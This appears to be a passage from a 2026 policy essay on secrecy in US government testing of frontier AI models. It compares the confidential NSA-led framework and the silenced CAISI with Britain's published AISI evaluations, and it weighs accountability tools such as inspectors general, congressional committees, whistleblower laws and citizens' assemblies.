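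The public seems not to have rallied. An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September, at about the time of the summit, found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 31% approved, while 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). These figures show that most people had not accepted his account by the end of September, but without an earlier poll that asked the same question, they can't show whether his posts changed anyone's mind.

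Public worry about AI helped his critics, but they needed much more from Congress. About eight in ten people in the poll said that keeping AI under human control was an important job for the government, but some may have meant audits and others Sanders's ban. Congress had passed neither by 4 December. The security argument closest to producing a law was about chips. Members of both parties were citing the threat from China to try to stop chip sales that Trump had approved.

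## Secrecy, oversight and public debate

Congress could debate Nvidia's chip sales because the public knew about them. It has much less information about the government's tests of frontier models. Officials finished a testing framework under Trump's June order by early August but kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part. Altman voluntarily told Axios that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

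### What security treatment gains and what it costs

Security agencies can act quickly. An agency writing an ordinary regulation usually has to publish a draft and respond to public comments, which often takes more than a year, but American law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from this procedure. Trump's order gave officials 60 days to design the tests, and they roughly met the deadline.

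The security agencies also have more money. Congress gave the national intelligence programme more than $70 billion in 2024, while the civilian testing office, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The National Security Agency (NSA) knows from experience how governments break into computers. It also has secure facilities where testers can study a dangerous model without spreading what they find.

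Mistakes are harder to find in secret work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an AI agent booked the right flight may miss a huge error along the way. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and each of five outside groups has a 30% chance of spotting it. If the method is public and the groups work independently, all five will miss the flaw about 17% of the time, so the risk of an undetected flaw falls from 10% to 1.7%. Under the June order, there may be no outside groups checking the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for which models need review and decides which models meet it.

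Secrecy also makes it easier for companies to capture an agency. Company staff can argue with the testers in private, where consumer groups can't hear or answer them. Khan's review of the OpenAI blueprint adds that a competent evaluator has to hire people from frontier companies, yet the blueprint has no rules on conflicts of interest or on how soon those hires may return to the companies. Security agencies also have their own interests. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it may value the same hacking abilities it is supposed to guard against.

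Secrecy also damages public trust. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit over the framework amid claims that it could hide corruption. These claims are weak evidence because they concern only what officials could be doing, but officials can't easily refute them without publishing the framework. In CBS News polling, nearly two-thirds of Americans already doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI.

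Workers and local communities may get no hearing, because nobody in a classified review has to consult them. The June tests measure hacking, so they don't cover a warehouse worker's fear of losing her job. In March 2025 Trump used a national security exemption in labour law to end collective bargaining for many federal employees, including most of those at the Department of Veterans Affairs. A town could likewise lose its say if the government put a data centre on a military base, where local planning rules often don't apply.

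### The best case for each side

Bostrom makes a strong general argument for secrecy in *Information Hazards* (2011), which describes how spreading true information can do harm. Nobody can take back a publication, and one malicious reader may be enough to cause the harm. If a tester gets a model to produce instructions for making a virus, a full account of the test contains those instructions.

That argument supports keeping technical details secret. Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends keeping the whole framework private, while accepting that secret tests don't inspire confidence and that nobody approves medicines or cars this way. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the reviews mainly give the government early knowledge of what is coming. Some of that knowledge will be useful for attack and defence, and the government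 would want to keep it private anyway. This is a good reason to withhold findings. But if the reviews don't certify safety, officials should say so publicly, or customers may assume that reviewed models are safe.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gives the best answer from the democratic side in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). He accepts that some policies would fail if officials announced them in advance. But citizens can't judge a policy they don't know exists, so he argues that the decision to keep something secret must itself be public. For example, citizens may not know where the police have placed an unmarked car, but they can know that the police use unmarked cars and vote for someone who would end the practice.

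Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions about model safety have "immense public consequence" and that officials should explain them publicly. He sees Clayton's leadership of the Super Intelligence Force as part of a push to leave model safety to executive discretion, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Davutoğlu adds that AI is part of civilian life in a way that most military technology isn't. Unlike secrecy about a missile, secrecy about a general-purpose model may affect most people's work and schooling.

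Bostrom and Thompson conflict less than they seem to, because officials can withhold dangerous technical details while publishing who makes the decisions and by what standard. Cases are harder when publishing the standard would itself help an attacker. Talk of enemies makes it easier to assume that this is always so, whereas risk-based securitisation relies on safety margins that officials can usually publish.

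### What should stay secret

| Item | Good reason for secrecy? | What the public should still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model | Yes | Whether the company meets a security standard |
| Biological test details | Yes | What the testers measured and the overall result |
| Unpatched software flaws | Yes, until a repair is available | How long the government may hold a flaw back |
| Risk thresholds | Disputed | The kind and level of ability that triggers a review |
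| Contract terms | Disputed | Which uses the contract permits and forbids |
| Incident counts | No | The number, type and severity of incidents |
| Criteria for blocking a release | No | The criteria, and a reason for each decision |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights, because a thief can use them and voters can't learn much about a company's conduct from billions of numbers. A company may decide to publish its weights, but the government has no reason to publish them on the company's behalf.

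Biological details are harder to withhold, because other scientists need them to check the work. In 2011 two research teams reported that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first wanted the journals to leave out the methods, but supported publication after reviewing revised papers in 2012. AI testers can often avoid this dilemma by reporting how much a model helped amateurs without explaining what it helped them do. Biologists with security clearances could then check the method.

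Secrecy about software flaws should have a time limit. For years the NSA kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it used for spying. Hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and released it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a repair the month before, but many organisations hadn't installed it, and in May the WannaCry attack used the tool and disrupted British hospitals. The clearinghouse in Trump's June order, which helps companies and agencies find and repair flaws together, is a reasonable way to keep the period of secrecy short.

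People have good reasons to disagree about how much of an AI risk threshold to publish. A company that knows the exact test can train its model to score just below the limit, and a foreign government can learn which attacks American testers don't look for. But a developer that knows nothing about the threshold can't tell whether its next model will need a review. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites export controls, under which officials publish limits such as the length of an encryption key but keep their assessment methods classified. Regulators could similarly publish a rule that requires a review when a model can break into a small company's network unaided, but keep the test networks secret.

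Contracts also combine details that could help an enemy, such as the number of analysts using a model and the systems it connects to, with terms that would not, such as a ban on mass surveillance. Americans learned about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over such limits largely because the two sides argued in public. Even published limits can depend on secret interpretations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that bans "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance with advanced AI. How much that protects people depends on what government lawyers consider lawful, so they should publish their interpretation too.

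Incident counts contain almost nothing that an attacker could use. With only about five frontier developers, a count may reveal which company had an accident, but sparing a company embarrassment is not a security reason for secrecy. The counts can be misread, because a rise from 4 incidents to 12 could mean that models have become more dangerous or that companies have become more honest. They will also leave out many incidents with open models, because developers can't see what happens after someone downloads a model's weights.

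The case for publishing the criteria for blocking a release became stronger in June 2026, when the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". De Mooy writes that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that customers had no published criteria or path to reinstatement to plan around. A university or bank that depends on a model needs to know what could make it unavailable. Officials may be unable to list every danger in advance, but they could keep a short-term emergency power for unforeseen ones, as the FRONTIER Act does, and still have to give a reason when they use it.

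### What British and American testers disclose

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies many of the same dangers as the American agencies but still publishes results. In July 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and explained why it had chosen them and how it tested them. Short tasks at four levels of difficulty measure particular skills, while simulated networks test whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack. Readers can assess these methods without learning how to carry out an attack themselves.

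AISI doesn't publish everything. In May 2024 it reported on five leading models, identifying them only by colour. Readers could see how capable such models were but didn't know which company to question.

CAISI used to disclose similar material. In late 2024, under its earlier name, it published joint reports with the British institute on pre-release tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. In November 2025, NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, published *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which covered a Chinese model's abilities in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics.

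In June 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out Trump's order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House also had CAISI remove a May announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which said that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's company had agreed to tests and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The announcement contained no test results, so removing it protected no dangerous detail. Some officials saw the restrictions as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing, which explains the removal better than security concerns do.

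CAISI still published some of its work. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared in July. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the Chinese model failed to achieve a full exploit, meaning complete control of the target program, in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models succeeded in 20 of them. The assessment therefore also gave Americans information about how well their own companies' models could hack. It also included a gap that matters to small businesses, reporting that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone gave it initial access.

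Politicians in both parties objected to the new secrecy. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, partly because its reports had warned businesses about flaws in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's 2025 AI plan had called for CAISI to study this and publish its findings as appropriate. Such findings would help readers more than hackers, so it is hard to see a security reason for withholding them.

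CAISI has also been unstable. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned in July. In November the Associated Press reported that the office still had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to the White House. Its budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, so a staff shortage may partly explain why it stopped publishing.

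Britain's example shows that a security remit doesn't require silence, but its institute, AISI, has an easier political position. Most of the companies it tests are American, so a bad result does less harm to British industry. AISI also depends on those companies for access to their models, which gives it a reason to be tactful about them, however much it publishes. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI had tested Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, as AISI's director acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee.

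### Ways to keep secret work answerable

Congress already combines public law with classified annexes. The bill it considers each year on the intelligence agencies is public, but a classified annex sets out most of the spending. Public limits let outsiders notice when a rule has become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted most exports of encryption with keys longer than 40 bits. In 1997 a graduate student found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, which strengthened the case for looser rules. Combining public law with classified annexes fails when officials interpret the law in secret, as they did when they read the PATRIOT Act as permission to collect nearly everyone's telephone records.

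The PATRIOT Act's sunset clauses did little while the public didn't know how officials were using the act's powers. De Mooy suggests linking expiry to disclosure, so that a testing framework would lapse or return to Congress if the reviewers repeatedly failed to report. That would give officials a reason to publish, though they could meet the requirement with reports that contain very little. Party leaders can also avoid a proper debate by putting the renewal in a bill that Congress has to pass, as they did in December 2023 when they extended a foreign surveillance law for four months through the annual defence bill.

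Separating civilian and security bodies prevents one agency from writing the standard, applying it and judging its own work. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, would make CAISI the government's main evaluator, with at least $84 million a year, and have the NSA help companies with security. The Federation of American Scientists proposes instead that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the standards, while NIST publishes the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. Those centres don't take money from AI developers, but they depend on the Defense Department. The civilian control of atomic energy that Congress established in 1946 shows that such a separation can last. It fails if the civilian body depends on the security agencies for information, or if the White House takes control of both.

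Inspectors general investigate their own departments, can usually see secret records, and report to Congress as well as to the department's head. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had misused its power to demand telephone and financial records without a judge's approval. An inspector could check whether AI testers had applied their criteria equally to a president's friends and critics. But presidents can dismiss inspectors. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the required notice. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

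Congressional committees can examine secrets on the public's behalf. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers recommend that a working group on AI and national security report regularly to Congress. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require the Commerce Department to notify the relevant committees of serious incidents.

The Senate Intelligence Committee shows both the value and the limits of legislators' access to classified information. At a public hearing in March 2013, committee member Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules stopped him from saying why. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leak. Committees therefore need a way to make information public over an agency's objection.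 The Senate has had such a procedure since 1976, but members have hardly ever used it because it is slow and risky for them.

Whistleblower laws protect employees who report wrongdoing, usually by banning employers from punishing them. American financial law and California's AI law offer models for such protections. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of AI security flaws and dangers to the public. Khan warns that a vague phrase such as "severe risk" makes protection hard to enforce, because an employee can't know in advance whether a court will agree that the risk was severe. An employee who takes classified test results to a newspaper may go to prison, so employees doing secret work need someone with a clearance who can receive their complaints and act on them.

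The whistleblower process for intelligence officers worked, with difficulty, in 2019. An intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint from Congress, but the inspector general told Congress that it existed, and the House later impeached Trump. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

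Citizens' assemblies let people without security clearances contribute to policy. Organisers choose members by lottery, adjusting the group to resemble the population, and the members hear evidence before making recommendations. Ireland convened 99 citizens in 2016 to consider abortion and other questions. Most of them favoured legalising abortion, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. An assembly on AI could consider how much risk is acceptable, or who should pay for data centres' electricity, without seeing model weights or instructions for making a virus.

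Assemblies usually cannot make anyone follow their advice. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of 150 French citizens on climate policy "without filter", but his government later dropped or weakened many of them. A lottery can also select few or none of the people with most at stake. If 2% of adults live near a planned data centre, an assembly of 100 will include about two of them, so the organisers would also have to take evidence in the affected towns.
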